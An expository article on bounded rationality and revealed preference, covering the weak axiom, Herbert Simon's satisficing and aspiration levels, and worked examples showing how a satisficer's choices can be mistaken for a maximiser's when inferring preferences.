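# Bounded rationality and the inference of preferences from behaviour

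## Preferences, choices and the step from one to the other

Behaviour is the main evidence we have about what other people want. Economists use purchases to estimate how much shoppers value different goods and to judge whether a tax leaves them worse off. Computer scientists write programs that estimate a person's goals from a record of her actions. Both need an account of how wants lead to actions. The traditional account in economics is that people choose perfectly. Herbert Simon, who introduced the term "bounded rationality", rejected this account, arguing that no one has the information or the computing power to choose perfectly.

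A chess player could hold a draw on her thirtieth move, but she makes a move that loses. An observer who assumes that she always picks the move that best serves her aims must conclude that she wanted to lose. That conclusion is absurd, and it results from the assumption of perfect choice.

Perfect play in chess is too complex for anyone to work out. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) therefore compares professional players' moves with the best moves a very strong chess program can find, and with the moves of a program restricted to play closer to human strength. The restricted program's moves suggest what a good player with limited computing power would do. Calling the difference between a professional's move and the best move an error makes sense only if the professional was trying to win, and researchers know this before they look at any moves.

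### Preferences and utility functions

A preference is a person's ranking of options from better to worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes it as an evaluation that is subjective, because it belongs to an agent, and comparative, because it sets one option against another, whereas a desire may concern a single thing.

Economists usually require the ranking to be complete and transitive. It is complete if, for any options x and y, the person ranks x at least as high as y, or y at least as high as x, or both. If both hold, she is indifferent between them. The ranking is transitive if, whenever she ranks x at least as high as y and y at least as high as z, she also ranks x at least as high as z.

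Real people may fail both conditions. Someone may have no answer to whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. Transitivity can fail when differences are too small to notice. Suppose there are 1,000 cups of coffee in a row, the first without sugar and each later one with one more grain than the cup before. A drinker who cannot taste one grain is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups, yet she may clearly prefer the first cup to the last.

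The best-known defence of transitivity is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. She starts with A. A dealer trades her C for A, then B for C, then A for B, leaving her with the stamp she started with and 30 cents less. The argument works only if she would always pay something for the next swap, whatever swaps she had already made, and a collector who noticed the pattern might refuse. Many economists still treat transitivity as a requirement of rationality.

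A utility function assigns numbers to options so that a preferred option has the higher number. Such numbers always exist for a complete and transitive ranking of finitely many options. One way to assign them is to give each option the number of options ranked no higher than it, including itself. Only the order of the numbers matters here. If a person prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice, then 3, 2 and 1 represent her ranking, and so do 300, 2 and −7.

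To learn how much more she likes one thing than another, an analyst needs richer evidence, usually her choices between lotteries. On a scale where tea is 1 and juice is 0, the utility of coffee is the probability p at which she is indifferent between coffee for certain and a lottery that gives tea with probability p and juice otherwise. This holds if her choices between lotteries meet the conditions of expected utility theory.

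### From choices to a ranking

An observer can see a person's choices but not their preferences in this sense. Economists describe choices with a choice function, which assigns to each menu (any non-empty set of available options) the one option the person takes from it.

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to define preference in terms of choice, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". When a shopper buys one bundle of goods but could have afforded another, *Revealed Preference and Order Representation* (Da Silva and Bonini, 2026) calls the bundle she bought "revealed preferred" to the one she left. Revealed preference is the inference that someone who chooses one option when another was available prefers the one she chose.

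The inference yields a sensible ranking only if the choices are consistent with one another. Economists use a condition called the weak axiom of revealed preference, which says that if a person ever chooses x when y is available, she never chooses y when x is available. Suppose that two people, Nora and Tomas, choose among three holiday resorts called Alder, Birch and Cedar.

| Menu | Nora takes | Tomas takes |
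|---|---|---|
| Alder, Birch | Alder | Alder |
| Birch, Cedar | Birch | Birch |
| Alder, Cedar | Alder | Cedar |
| Alder, Birch, Cedar | Alder | Alder |

Nora's choices obey the axiom, and they rank Alder first, Birch second and Cedar third. The choices of anyone who obeys the axiom on all four menus also fix a ranking of the resorts. Such a person's choices from the pairs cannot form a circle. If she took Alder over Birch, Birch over Cedar and Cedar over Alder, any choice from the full menu would break the axiom. Taking Alder there, for instance, would conflict with taking Cedar over Alder. Without a circle, she takes one resort over both others and a second over the third, which gives the ranking. To obey the axiom, she must also take the top resort from the full menu, because she chose it over each of the others in the pairs.

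The condition is demanding. Three options allow 24 patterns of choice (two possibilities for each of the three pairs, times three for the full menu), and only six obey the axiom, one for each strict ranking. The axiom rules out cycles only if the observer also sees a choice from the full menu. If the observer saw only choices from pairs, a person could choose A over B, B over C and C over A without breaking the axiom, because no two options would appear together in more than one menu. Rubinstein and Salant (2008) give the general result for a finite set of options in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*. A choice function over all menus picks the top of some ranking if and only if it satisfies a condition that, for single choices, is equivalent to the weak axiom.

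Tomas chooses differently from Nora on only one menu, but that is enough to prevent us from inferring consistent preferences from his choices. He takes Alder from the full menu, which implies that he prefers Alder to Cedar, but he takes Cedar when only those two are available, which implies the opposite. Rubinstein and Salant note that the order in which such a person decides affects the outcome. Tomas takes Alder when he sees all three resorts at once. If an agent first lets him accept or decline Birch, and he declines, he then chooses between Alder and Cedar and takes Cedar.

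The axiom can also fail in different ways. When it holds, an analyst gets a complete and transitive ranking that accounts for every choice. When it fails, either there is no such ranking or the ranking doesn't account for every choice, and Schenone (2023) observes that the failure alone leaves it unclear which. Tomas's choices from the pairs form a circle, so they give no ranking. Another guest might choose from the pairs exactly as Nora does and then take Birch from the full menu. Her choices from the pairs would give a complete and transitive ranking with Alder on top, but that ranking would wrongly predict that she takes Alder from the full menu.

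Even Nora's case rests on the assumption that she is never indifferent. A person who was indifferent among all three resorts could have made Nora's choices, Tomas's, or any others. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017) concludes that an experimenter who wants to learn a preference from choices must first restrict the set of preferences she considers possible.

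### What economists mean by a preference

Economists and philosophers disagree about what such a ranking is. On the mental reading, a preference is a person's evaluation of the options, a state of mind that exists before she chooses and guides her choice. On the behavioural reading, which follows Samuelson's proposal, a preference is a summary of choices, so Nora's preference cannot be the cause of her choices. Most economists did not fully adopt Samuelson's proposal, and Samuelson himself may have changed his mind. Philosophers still argue over whether the concept economists use today is the everyday mental one or a separate theoretical one.

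Rubinstein and Salant distinguish mental preferences from behavioural preferences and give cases in which the two diverge. In one, a man receives the files of two job candidates, A and B, in alphabetical order. He ignores the contents and picks A because he likes whatever is on top of the pile, so an observer would be wrong to conclude that he thinks A is the better candidate. In their extreme case, a person has a clear notion of what makes her happy but, because of some fault or a bad rule of thumb, behaves in a way that gets her as little of it as possible. Her choices always obey the weak axiom, but the ranking they reveal is the reverse of her mental preferences.

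This person resembles the chess player. Her choices can satisfy the weak axiom even when they are mistaken, because the axiom tests only whether some ranking fits them. A defender of the behavioural reading could accept this and reply that he needs her behavioural preference only to predict what she will do, which it still does. Welfare judgements are harder for him to defend. Rubinstein and Salant imagine two people who each choose action a or action b. Both like matching at a best, matching at b second and a mismatch least. Each person's choices can show that she wants to match the other, but not that she prefers matching at a to matching at b, because neither controls what the other does. An economist who calls the outcome at b inefficient is therefore relying on a preference that these choices do not reveal.

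On the mental reading, a mistake is easy to define as taking an option that the person ranks lower than another she could have had. On the behavioural reading, an analyst can call a choice a mistake only by comparing it with the pattern of the person's other choices. A further question is whether people who choose imperfectly have stable preferences at all. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise how behavioural economists answer it.

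### Choices over many steps

Choosing a resort takes one decision, but a game of chess takes dozens, and each move changes what the player can do next. Researchers describe behaviour in such problems with states and actions. A state is the agent's situation, such as a position on the board, and an action is something the agent can do there, such as a legal move. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state. A reward function is a utility function for these problems that assigns a number to each action in each state.

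For example, a translator might be either rested or tired each evening (the two states) and choose either to translate or to sleep (the two actions). Translating leaves her tired the next evening, and sleeping leaves her rested. Her reward is 4 for translating when rested, 1 for translating when tired, and 0 for sleeping. If she starts tired and translates every evening, she collects 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 over four evenings. If she starts tired and follows the policy "sleep when tired, translate when rested", she collects 0 + 4 + 0 + 4 = 8.

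An observer who treated each evening as a separate choice from a menu would see her sleep when she could have translated, and would infer that when tired she likes sleeping more than translating. But she likes it less, since her reward function assigns 0 to sleeping when tired and 1 to translating, and she sleeps for the sake of the following evening.

The size of the rewards now matters, not only their order. If the reward for translating when rested drops from 4 to 1.5, the ranking of single evenings stays the same, but the best policy changes, because alternating now yields a total of 3 over four evenings and translating every evening yields 4.

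Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system is given a reward function and looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, describes inverse reinforcement learning as its dual, which infers the rewards from behaviour.

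### The model of the chooser

The translator's policy has another explanation. Suppose she never thinks beyond the current evening and sleeping is worth 2 to her, with the other rewards as before. When tired, she compares 2 with 1 and sleeps. When rested, she compares 4 with 2 and translates. She has the same policy as the translator who plans ahead, but a different reward function. An observer who knew whether she plans ahead could rule out one of the two explanations.

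Every method of inferring preferences from behaviour works with the same relation:

observed choice = preference + a model of how the chooser chooses

The plus sign is not literal, since the model describes how the person acts on her preference. An observer sees only the left-hand side and must know or assume a model to solve for the preference. Classical revealed preference is the special case in which the model is perfect choice, which *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2007) calls "100 percent rationality". Statistical methods use a different model. In one that Chambers and colleagues study, the person picks the better of two options more than half the time, but not always.

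The same record of behaviour supports a different conclusion under a different model of how the person chooses. If the chess player looks only two moves ahead, and the flaw in her losing move showed only on the fourth, then it is the move she would have played if she wanted to win.

Tomas's choices also make sense under a procedure that Rubinstein and Salant describe. A guest first eliminates any resort if another on the menu has more stars and a lower price, then applies a more complicated rule to the rest. Suppose Birch has more stars than Cedar and a lower price. When all three resorts are on the menu, Tomas eliminates Cedar and chooses Alder over Birch. Without Birch, Cedar stays in, and he prefers it to Alder. An observer who knows that Tomas chooses this way can recover the details from the same reversal that prevented the inference under perfect choice. Tomas chose Cedar over Alder,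 but when Birch was added he chose neither Cedar nor Birch, so Birch must have eliminated Cedar.

Mistaken beliefs can have the same effect. Kőszegi and Rabin imagine a woman betting on a fair coin. After three heads in a row, she turns down a bet that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails, and takes one that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails. The bet she takes pays less on average, $102.50 rather than $105. After three tails she makes the opposite error, and she makes neither error when she has seen no flips. The natural explanation is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of one side makes the other more likely.

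Now she bets for fruit. After three heads, she turns down a bet that pays five oranges on heads and five apples on tails, and takes one that pays four apples on heads and four oranges on tails. Her money bets showed that she expects tails, so she has given up a piece of fruit to get oranges on the side she expects, which means she likes oranges more than apples. An observer who assumes that she knows the odds would think she gave up the fruit for nothing.

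Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, draw the general lesson that people's behaviour can reveal what they prefer even when it fails to get it for them. To infer a bettor's preferences from her bets on a coin, their method must still assume that a dollar is worth the same to her whether the coin lands heads or tails, and none of her choices can confirm this. For example, her bets alone could not refute the claim that she simply enjoys betting on tails after a run of heads.

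They argue that the classical method is no better in this respect. A person who chooses candy over an apple might be happier if only the apple were on offer, because the candy tempts her and resisting it is unpleasant. Even if she never makes a mistake, an economist who concludes from her choice that she is better off with candy available has to assume that her well-being does not depend on what else was on offer.

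## What Simon meant by bounded rationality

Herbert Simon (1916–2001) wanted a model of choice that a real person could carry out. He trained in political science and administration, and later won the Turing Award and the Nobel prize in economics. According to *Herbert Simon, 1916–2001*, an annotated bibliography, he once described himself as a monomaniac about decision-making.

Simon came to the subject through organisations. In *Administrative Behavior* (1947) he held that efficiency means getting the largest result from the resources available, which need not be the largest result overall, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* points out. The book also raised the puzzle of why real firms have so many problems of internal structure, when most of these would disappear if everyone in the firm had complete knowledge and unlimited skill at calculation. In *A Behavioral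 Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon thought the puzzle would vanish if economists replaced the perfect chooser with "a choosing organism of limited knowledge and ability".

### The elements of a choice

The 1955 paper begins with six elements that models of rational choice generally need, whether the chooser is perfectly rational or limited. Suppose a woman is looking for a flat to rent.

| Symbol | Element | In the search for a flat |
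|---|---|---|
| A | the options available | every flat to let in the city |
| Å | the options she considers, all of them in A | the six flats she has looked up |
| S | the possible outcomes | a quiet home, a noisy home, and so on |
| V(s) | the pay-off of outcome s | 10 for quiet, 2 for noisy |
| S_a | the outcomes that may follow from option a | quiet or noisy, for a flat above a café |
| P_a(s) | the probability of outcome s if she takes a | one half each, for the same flat |

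Later writers call the set Å the consideration set. The last two rows describe her information. She may have the first without the second if, for example, she knows that the flat above the café could turn out either way but has no idea of the odds.

Simon builds three classical rules from these elements. Under the max-min rule, the chooser takes the option whose worst outcome is best. Under the probabilistic rule, she takes the option with the highest expected pay-off. The third rule applies when she knows exactly what each option will bring, and she takes the one with the highest pay-off. Suppose a second flat, on a street she knows well, is sure to give her 5. Under the max-min rule she takes the second flat, because the flat above the café could give her only 2. Under the probabilistic rule she takes the flat above the café, because its expected pay-off is 6, the average of 10 and 2.

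All three rules require her to foresee every outcome, give each one a pay-off, and rank any two of them. One rule also requires her to know the probability of each outcome, and another requires her to know for certain which outcome will follow from each choice. Simon's "first empirical proposition" was that there was no evidence that people perform these computations in choices of any complexity. He conceded that the unconscious might be a better decision-maker than the conscious mind, and that his own alternatives rested on "casual empiricism".

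### Good enough

Simon's first simplification reduces the pay-offs to two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory. The boundary between them is the aspiration level, a term he took from psychology. The chooser picks out a set of outcomes that would all satisfy her, then looks for an option whose possible outcomes all lie in that set. If the flat-hunter's aspiration level is 4, the flat above the café fails because it might be noisy, and the second flat passes.

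This saves work because she no longer has to find out everything about every option, only enough to tell whether an option could turn out to be unsatisfactory. Simon thought that chess players choose this way in the middle of a game. On the 20th move, White has some idea of what a clearly won position would look like by the 30th. He considers a move that might lead to such a position and checks Black's replies. If Black has an escape, White drops the move and considers another. Eight moves by each side allow about 10^24 legal continuations, but Simon found in two positions that examining fewer than 100 was enough. An expert who plays like this may still lose, because his opponent may have an escape in a line he never examined.

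An obvious objection to a two-valued pay-off is that it treats all acceptable outcomes alike. A man selling his house may regard $15,000 as acceptable, but he would surely choose $25,000 over $16,000. One of Simon's replies is that sellers seldom face such a choice, because offers come one after another and the seller must accept or refuse each before he sees the next. Another reply is that two values may be a fair approximation when additional money matters less and less to the seller.

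When more than one option is good enough, the theory has to predict which one the person takes. Simon answered that people often examine options in sequence and take the first satisfactory one. This prediction is definite for the house sale, because the buyers determine the order of the offers. It is much weaker for chess, because a player who sees a forced mate plays it without looking for another, and no theory predicts which mate he will notice first. In his 1956 paper, *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*, Simon used the word "satisfice" for choosing an option because it is satisfactory.

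### Goals with no common scale

Classical theory requires a single scale of pay-offs. But a person comparing jobs may care about salary, climate, pleasant work and prestige, and have no rate at which she would trade one for another. Simon therefore treats the pay-off as a list of numbers, one for each goal, and gives each goal its own aspiration level. An outcome is satisfactory only if it reaches the aspiration level for every goal.

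Suppose a job seeker wants at least $60,000 a year and a commute of no more than 40 minutes. A job that pays $90,000 with an hour's commute fails despite its salary. A job that pays $62,000 with a 35-minute commute passes, and if it comes up first she takes it. She may then never hear of a third job that pays $75,000 and is only 30 minutes away. The third job is better on both counts, but she can miss it without being confused about either salary or commute.

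Simon used the same device in two more cases. In a group, the numbers on the list can stand for the pay-offs of different members. Under uncertainty, they can stand for the pay-offs of each possible outcome, and the aspiration level becomes a guaranteed minimum. Economists usually reduce such a list to a single scale by adding something, such as indifference curves for one person's competing goals or probabilities for uncertain outcomes. Simon's rule doesn't need this addition, but it can't determine which of two satisfactory options is better.

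### Aspiration levels that move

If the flat-hunter's standards are too high, no flat will pass. Simon therefore proposed that the aspiration level changes with experience, rising when satisfactory options are easy to find and falling when they are hard to find. Over a series of choices, this tends to leave at least one satisfactory option, but not many. He called the principle vague and did not settle on a formula.

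She may also respond to failure by adding flats to the six she started with and keeping her standards where they were. Simon calls an organism more persistent if it relies more on widening its search than on lowering its aspirations. He had seen people do something like this when he gave students and friends a business problem in which one option would lead to either a very large profit or ruin, with no way of computing the odds. They were reluctant to choose from the options he had allowed them and tried to invent safer ones.

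Experience can also change the pay-offs themselves. Simon writes that an organism "doesn't know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten cheese". A first taste is therefore valuable partly for the information it gives, and an observer who sees someone buy cheese once may be seeing them find out how much they like it.

### Selling a house

The appendix to the 1955 paper works out how a fully informed seller would set her acceptance price, the lowest offer she will take on a given day. To get the highest expected sale price, she sets each day's acceptance price equal to what she can expect to get if she refuses that day's offer and chooses optimally afterwards. She calculates these prices by starting with the last day and working back.

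Suppose she receives one offer a day for three days and must sell by the third. Each offer is equally likely to be $12,000, $14,000, $16,000 or $20,000, and waiting costs her nothing.

| Day | Best acceptance price | Expected sale price if the house is still unsold that morning |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | any offer | $15,500 |
| 2 | $15,500 | $16,750 |
| 1 | $16,750 | $17,562.50 |

On the third day she gets the average offer, $15,500. On the second she should therefore refuse $12,000 and $14,000 and take $16,000 or $20,000. She has a one-in-four chance of each of the offers she would take, and a one-in-two chance of going on to the third day, so she can expect

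¼ × $16,000 + ¼ × $20,000 + ½ × $15,500 = $16,750.

On the first day only $20,000 beats that figure.

Once the seller has set her acceptance price, she only has to compare each offer with it. But to set it, she needs the probability of every offer on every later day. Simon thought that a seller without this information would settle for "a more bumbling kind of rationality". She would start with a high price, watch the offers, and adjust the price until someone met it, without calculating any probabilities.

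In this example the bumbling seller can do very well. If she asks for $18,000 on the first day, drops to $15,000 on the second and takes anything on the third, she accepts the same offers as the optimal seller. If she holds out for $15,000 on both of the first two days, her expected price is $17,375, only $187.50 below the best possible. But her success depends on the level she sets. At $13,000 on both days she would lose nearly $1,000 on average, and the theory of satisficing gives her no reason to choose $15,000 over $13,000.

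### An organism that hardly calculates

Simon's 1955 paper starts from the chooser's limits. In his 1956 paper, he turned to the chooser's environment and asked how simple a creature's method of choice could be if it only had to survive. Franks (1994), in *Collective Intelligence and Limited Rationality in the Organization of Ant Colonies*, restates the 1956 model and suggests that it makes Simon one of the first behavioural ecologists.

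An animal lives on a network of paths. Where paths meet there is occasionally a heap of food, enough for one meal, and the heaps are scattered at random. The animal wanders until it sees food, goes to it and eats. If it has energy to spare after that, it rests. Four numbers describe its situation:

- p, the proportion of meeting points that have food;
- d, the average number of paths leading on from each point;
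- v, the number of moves ahead that the animal can see;
- H, the number of moves it can make between meals without starving.

Each move brings d^v new points into view. The chance that none of them has food is (1 − p) raised to the power d^v. The animal must see food within its first H − v moves, since it needs the last v moves to reach it. It starves if every one of those moves reveals nothing, so

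chance of starving = (1 − p)^((H − v) × d^v).

Suppose one point in 10,000 has food, ten paths lead from each point, the animal can see three moves ahead, and H − v is 100. Each move then reveals 1,000 new points and has about a 9.5 per cent chance of revealing food. Over 100 moves the chance of starving is about 1 in 22,000, which Franks gives as one in 10,000. If the animal could store a third more energy, so that H − v was 133, the risk would fall to about 1 in 600,000. Seeing four moves ahead instead of three would reduce the risk far more, to below 1 in 10^40. An animal that found food only by walking onto it would have about a 1 per cent chance of a meal in 100 moves.

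The animal finds food mostly by eyesight and calculates almost nothing. It never compares two routes or estimates how much food lies in any direction. A biologist who watched it survive meal after meal might wrongly conclude that it had an excellent foraging plan.

How far this applies to people depends on how closely their surroundings resemble the animal's. In 1967 the organisation theorist Fred Emery sorted environments into four classes, which Franks also describes. Emery put the animal's world in the simplest class, because the food forms no pattern and so there is nothing to learn. In the second class the food is patterned, and some locations are better than others. The third adds competitors, and in the fourth the environment also changes of its own accord. The behavioural ecologists David Stephens and John Krebs criticised Simon's suggestion that organisms satisfice. Franks grants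 that in a long struggle for existence efficient organisms should replace those that are merely good enough, but holds that a complex environment still limits how good any animal's decisions can be.

### Procedural rationality

The phrase "bounded rationality", Simon's shorthand for the programme he had already begun, appeared in 1957 in his collection *Models of Man*, which reprinted both papers. The programme is easier to state using a distinction he drew in *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976). Behaviour is substantively rational when it suits the agent's goals under the given conditions, and procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation.

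His example is the cheapest diet that supplies enough of each nutrient. Given the prices and the contents of each food, there is one substantively rational answer, which does not depend on the shopper's mind. Someone who studies procedural rationality wants to know how a person or a computer could find the answer, and how much work that would take. For some problems the work is too great. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 20 cities has about 6 × 10^16 routes to compare. Telling him to take the shortest one is no use if he cannot find it, so a theory of rationality for such problems has to be a theory of good methods.

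Under substantive rationality, an economist can predict a choice from the person's goal and circumstances alone. Under procedural rationality, Simon argues, the economist also needs to know what information the person has, how she represents the problem and what methods she can use.

### Bounded rationality and irrationality

Simon used "boundedly rational" to describe people who reason sensibly with limited time and memory, although the phrase is sometimes a polite way to call someone foolish. He observes that when psychologists call behaviour irrational, they tend to mean an impulsive response without enough thought. An expert chess player who examines fewer than 100 lines of play, by contrast, has thought hard. She has used her limited time and memory on the moves that look most promising, and she may be as rational as a human being can be at the board. A person who sells her house in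 a panic to the first caller may get the same price as a careful satisficer, but only the satisficer accepted the offer because it met her standard.

Some behaviour is harder to classify. In one kind of experiment that Simon describes, people see a random sequence in which 70 per cent of the symbols are X and the rest are O, and get a reward for each symbol they predict correctly. Always guessing X would be right 70 per cent of the time, but almost nobody does this. People look for a pattern and guess X about 70 per cent of the time, which makes them right on only 58 per cent of trials (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The behaviour is not substantively rational, because they earn less than they would by always guessing X, but looking for patterns is a sensible habit in a world that has many.

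### Biases and good rules of thumb

Two later research programmes address many of the same questions. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky studied how people's judgements and choices depart from the theories of probability and expected utility. In one of their experiments, which Simon cites, people revised their estimates without regard to how reliable the new evidence was. Their 1979 prospect theory includes several such departures in a model of risky choice. In this model, people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point, and losses weigh more than gains of the same size. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an early estimate of 2.25 for the ratio of the weight of losses to that of gains, and a mean of 1.97 from a 2024 meta-analysis.

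Prospect theory is compatible with Simon's view, and an aspiration level can even serve as the reference point. But prospect theory describes how people value risky options, while Simon wanted to know how people decide when they cannot do the arithmetic. Following prospect theory's formulas exactly would take more arithmetic than calculating expected utility.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues study what they call ecological rationality, the fit between a decision rule and the environment where someone uses it. They take up the theme of the 1956 paper but make a bolder claim. Simon at first studied people "who satisfice because they have not the wits to maximize", whereas Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton argued in 2009 that a mind with simple, biased rules can be better off than one without them.

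The argument comes from statistics. A flexible method of prediction, fitted to a few observations, picks up accidents of the sample along with the real pattern. A cruder method makes the same kind of error every time but is less affected by these accidents, so its total error on new cases may be smaller. Gigerenzer's group found that counting the signs for and against a prediction could be more accurate than linear regression when samples were small. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the usual way of splitting error into these two parts holds for squared error, and that other measures of error behave differently. The result shows that ignoring information can help someone judge accurately what is the case, but it doesn't settle how she should choose between goals she cannot compare.

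### Is a bounded agent a maximiser after all?

Many economists accept everything Simon said about human limits but deny that it calls for a new theory of choice. They argue that because information costs money and thinking takes time, a person who stops at a good-enough option is still maximising, since a longer search would not have been worth the extra money and time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates this view with the economists George Stigler, who wrote on the cost of information in 1961, and Kenneth Arrow.

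In 1967, the statistician Leonard Savage gave the example of a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. The digit follows from what she already knows, so a perfectly rational agent would compute it. Suppose the prize is $10. A guess has a one in ten chance of being right and is worth $1, so computing the digit gains her $9 more than guessing. If the work would cost her $20 in lost time, the sensible choice is to guess.

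Cognitive scientists have turned the same idea into a method. In what they call rational analysis, a researcher specifies a person's goal and environment, works out the best solution, and compares it with what people do. Resource-rational analysis, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in 2020, adds the mind's limited computing resources to the problem. The researcher looks for the way of thinking that does best once its own costs count against it:

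net value of a way of thinking = expected pay-off of the choices it leads to − cost of the thinking

On this approach a shortcut that looks like a bias may turn out to be the best use of a limited mind.

Simon had anticipated the proposal in 1955. He wrote that if we could measure pay-offs and search costs on one scale, we could speak of an optimal degree of persistence. But he objected that the person choosing does not in general know these costs and has no weights for combining her different goals. For example, the optimal acceptance price saves the house seller from examining every offer, but she needs far more information to calculate it than to use it.

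This leads to the regress objection. Suppose the woman betting on π wants to decide rationally whether to compute the digit. She must estimate how long the computation would take, but estimating also takes thought, so she must first decide whether the estimate is worth making. That decision takes thought too, and so on without end. Each new problem may be no easier than the last. Savage suspected that any attempt to include the effort of thinking in the theory would end in paradox, though he admitted that he could not prove it.

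In practice, a rough guess about how long a computation would take often requires little effort and is enough to decide whether to do it. Someone who defends counting computation costs can therefore reply that nobody needs to carry the regress far. But whoever relies on the guess is judging it good enough, without calculating whether a better one would be worth the effort.

The more ambitious reply to the regress is that the person does not do the optimising herself. In 1953 Milton Friedman defended economic models by arguing that people behave "as if" they maximised, whatever goes on in their heads. If evolution or learning has given someone a good rule for when to stop thinking, she can follow it without working out why it is good. The regress is a problem only for a theory that requires her to deliberate about how long to deliberate.

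That reply answers the regress, but it replaces a claim about reasoning with a claim about history, which needs evidence. Researchers have found near-optimal performance in perception and in the control of movement. Choosing a pension is different because few people do it often enough to learn from the results. When behaviour doesn't match the predicted optimum, researchers often revise the goal or the constraints and try again. This is dangerous because a researcher with enough freedom to make such revisions can make nearly any behaviour appear optimal.

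Simon ended the regress with a rule that nobody has chosen. A person's aspiration level rises after success and falls after failure, and the person does not first have to establish that this is the best way to adjust it. Simon wrote that one can always compare two procedures by a broader standard, provided one makes clear which level one is discussing. By 1976 he accepted that satisficing can formally be described as optimising with a cost of computation, but he thought this description left out the change of question, from what the best solution is to how anyone could find a reasonable one.

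Simon also objected to the "as if" defence for another reason. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, he complained that Friedman and other distinguished economists had excluded the study of how people actually decide from economics. An economist who wants to learn what people prefer has more reason to take this complaint seriously than one who only wants to predict sales, because her answer depends on how people choose.

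Suppose the house seller has no deadline, but the four possible offers are the same. A satisficer with an aspiration level of $15,000 refuses $12,000 and $14,000 and takes $16,000 or $20,000. A maximiser who loses $1,500 for every day she waits does the same. If she holds out for more than $15,000, her next offer has a one-in-four chance of beating that figure by $1,000 and a one-in-four chance of beating it by $5,000. The average gain is $1,500, exactly what the wait costs her. Any daily cost between $1,000 and $2,000 would lead her to take the same offers. An economist who assumes that the seller maximises will infer that she strongly dislikes waiting, but if she is a satisficer, she may not mind waiting at all.

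A change in her circumstances might show whether she is a maximiser or a satisficer, though more offers of the same kind will not. Suppose the town's main employer announces that it will close, and everyone expects lower offers from tomorrow. A maximiser will lower her acceptance price tonight, while a satisficer whose aspiration level moves only with the offers she has received will keep hers at $15,000 until the low offers arrive.

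## Inferring preferences from someone who settles for good enough

Suppose someone chooses exactly as Simon's satisficer does. An observer who assumes that she maximises can get her preferences wrong, and her choices may be so consistent that he cannot detect the mistake from them alone.

### Four cafés on one street

Four cafés, a, b, c and d, stand in that order along a street. Lunch is worth 5 to Ines at a, 9 at b, 3 at c and 7 at d. She walks from a towards d and eats at the first open café that is good enough, meaning that lunch there is worth at least her aspiration level of 4. If no open café is good enough, she eats at the last open one. Some cafés close on some days, so an observer sees her choose from different sets of cafés.

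| Open cafés | What happens | Ines takes | Ines prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | she stops at a and never reaches b | a | b |
| a, c | she stops at a | a | a |
| a, d | she stops at a and never reaches d | a | d |
| b, c | she stops at b | b | b |
| b, d | she stops at b | b | b |
| c, d | c is not good enough, so she walks on to d | d | d |

These choices satisfy the weak axiom and reveal the ranking a, b, d, c, but her true ranking is b, d, a, c. The observer cannot detect the error from larger menus either, because she takes a whenever it is open and b when only a is closed. Her choices from all 11 menus of two or more cafés match those of a perfect maximiser who likes a best. When a is closed and the other three are open, she goes to b, where lunch is worth 4 more to her, yet the observer would conclude that the closure made her worse off.

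The same thing happens with any satisficer who always examines options in the same order. An observer will infer a ranking that lists the good-enough options in the order the satisficer examines them, followed by the others in reverse order. She always takes the available option highest in this ranking, as a maximiser with the same ranking would. *Decisions over Sequences* (2022) describes satisficing over sets as indistinguishable from maximising a preference, whatever the threshold.

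A test of consistency can't show that someone has compared her options. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) uses data from an experiment in which 277 members of a social network for knitters chose from each of the 11 menus of two or more dresses that can be made from four knitted dresses. For 195 of them (70.4 per cent), a strict ranking of the dresses explains every choice. In a second experiment, with five ponchos, the same was true of 50.3 per cent of 336 people. Many of the knitters may well have compared all the dresses, which is easy when there are only four. But someone who always looked at the dresses in the same order and took the first she liked would also have passed the test.

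An observer who knows that Ines satisfices, and which way she walks, won't wrongly conclude that she prefers a to b. He can tell that a and b are good enough and that c is not, but he can't tell whether d is, because she comes to d last and would eat there either way.

### Lists in different orders

The observer learns more if the order changes and he can see it. Rubinstein and Salant (2006), in *A model of choice from lists*, study a chooser who meets her options one after another, and who may choose differently when the same options come in a different order. Suppose that on some days Ines starts from the other end of the street. If a and b are open she now eats at b, and if d is open she eats there. Seeing her choose from the same two cafés in both directions, the observer can draw one of three conclusions:

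- if she takes the same café both times, she prefers it;
- if she takes whichever comes first, both are good enough;
- if she takes whichever comes last, neither is good enough.

Ines takes whichever of a, b and d comes first, and she takes any of them over c, whichever order they come in. The observer can now sort the cafés into good enough and not good enough, but he still can't rank a, b and d. If there were a fifth café, e, worth 2 to her, she would take whichever of c and e came last, and he couldn't rank those two either.

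Rubinstein and Salant consider someone who chooses from a list and whose choice never changes when an option she did not take is removed. They prove that she behaves like someone who picks the top of a ranking with ties, and who settles each tie by always taking the first of the tied options or always the last. Only one such ranking fits her choices. A satisficer's ranking has just two levels, good enough and not good enough, like the two-valued pay-offs in Simon's 1955 paper. An analyst who took this ranking for Ines's preference would wrongly conclude that she is indifferent between a and b. She never compares them, and b is worth almost twice as much to her as a.

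### Provisional choices

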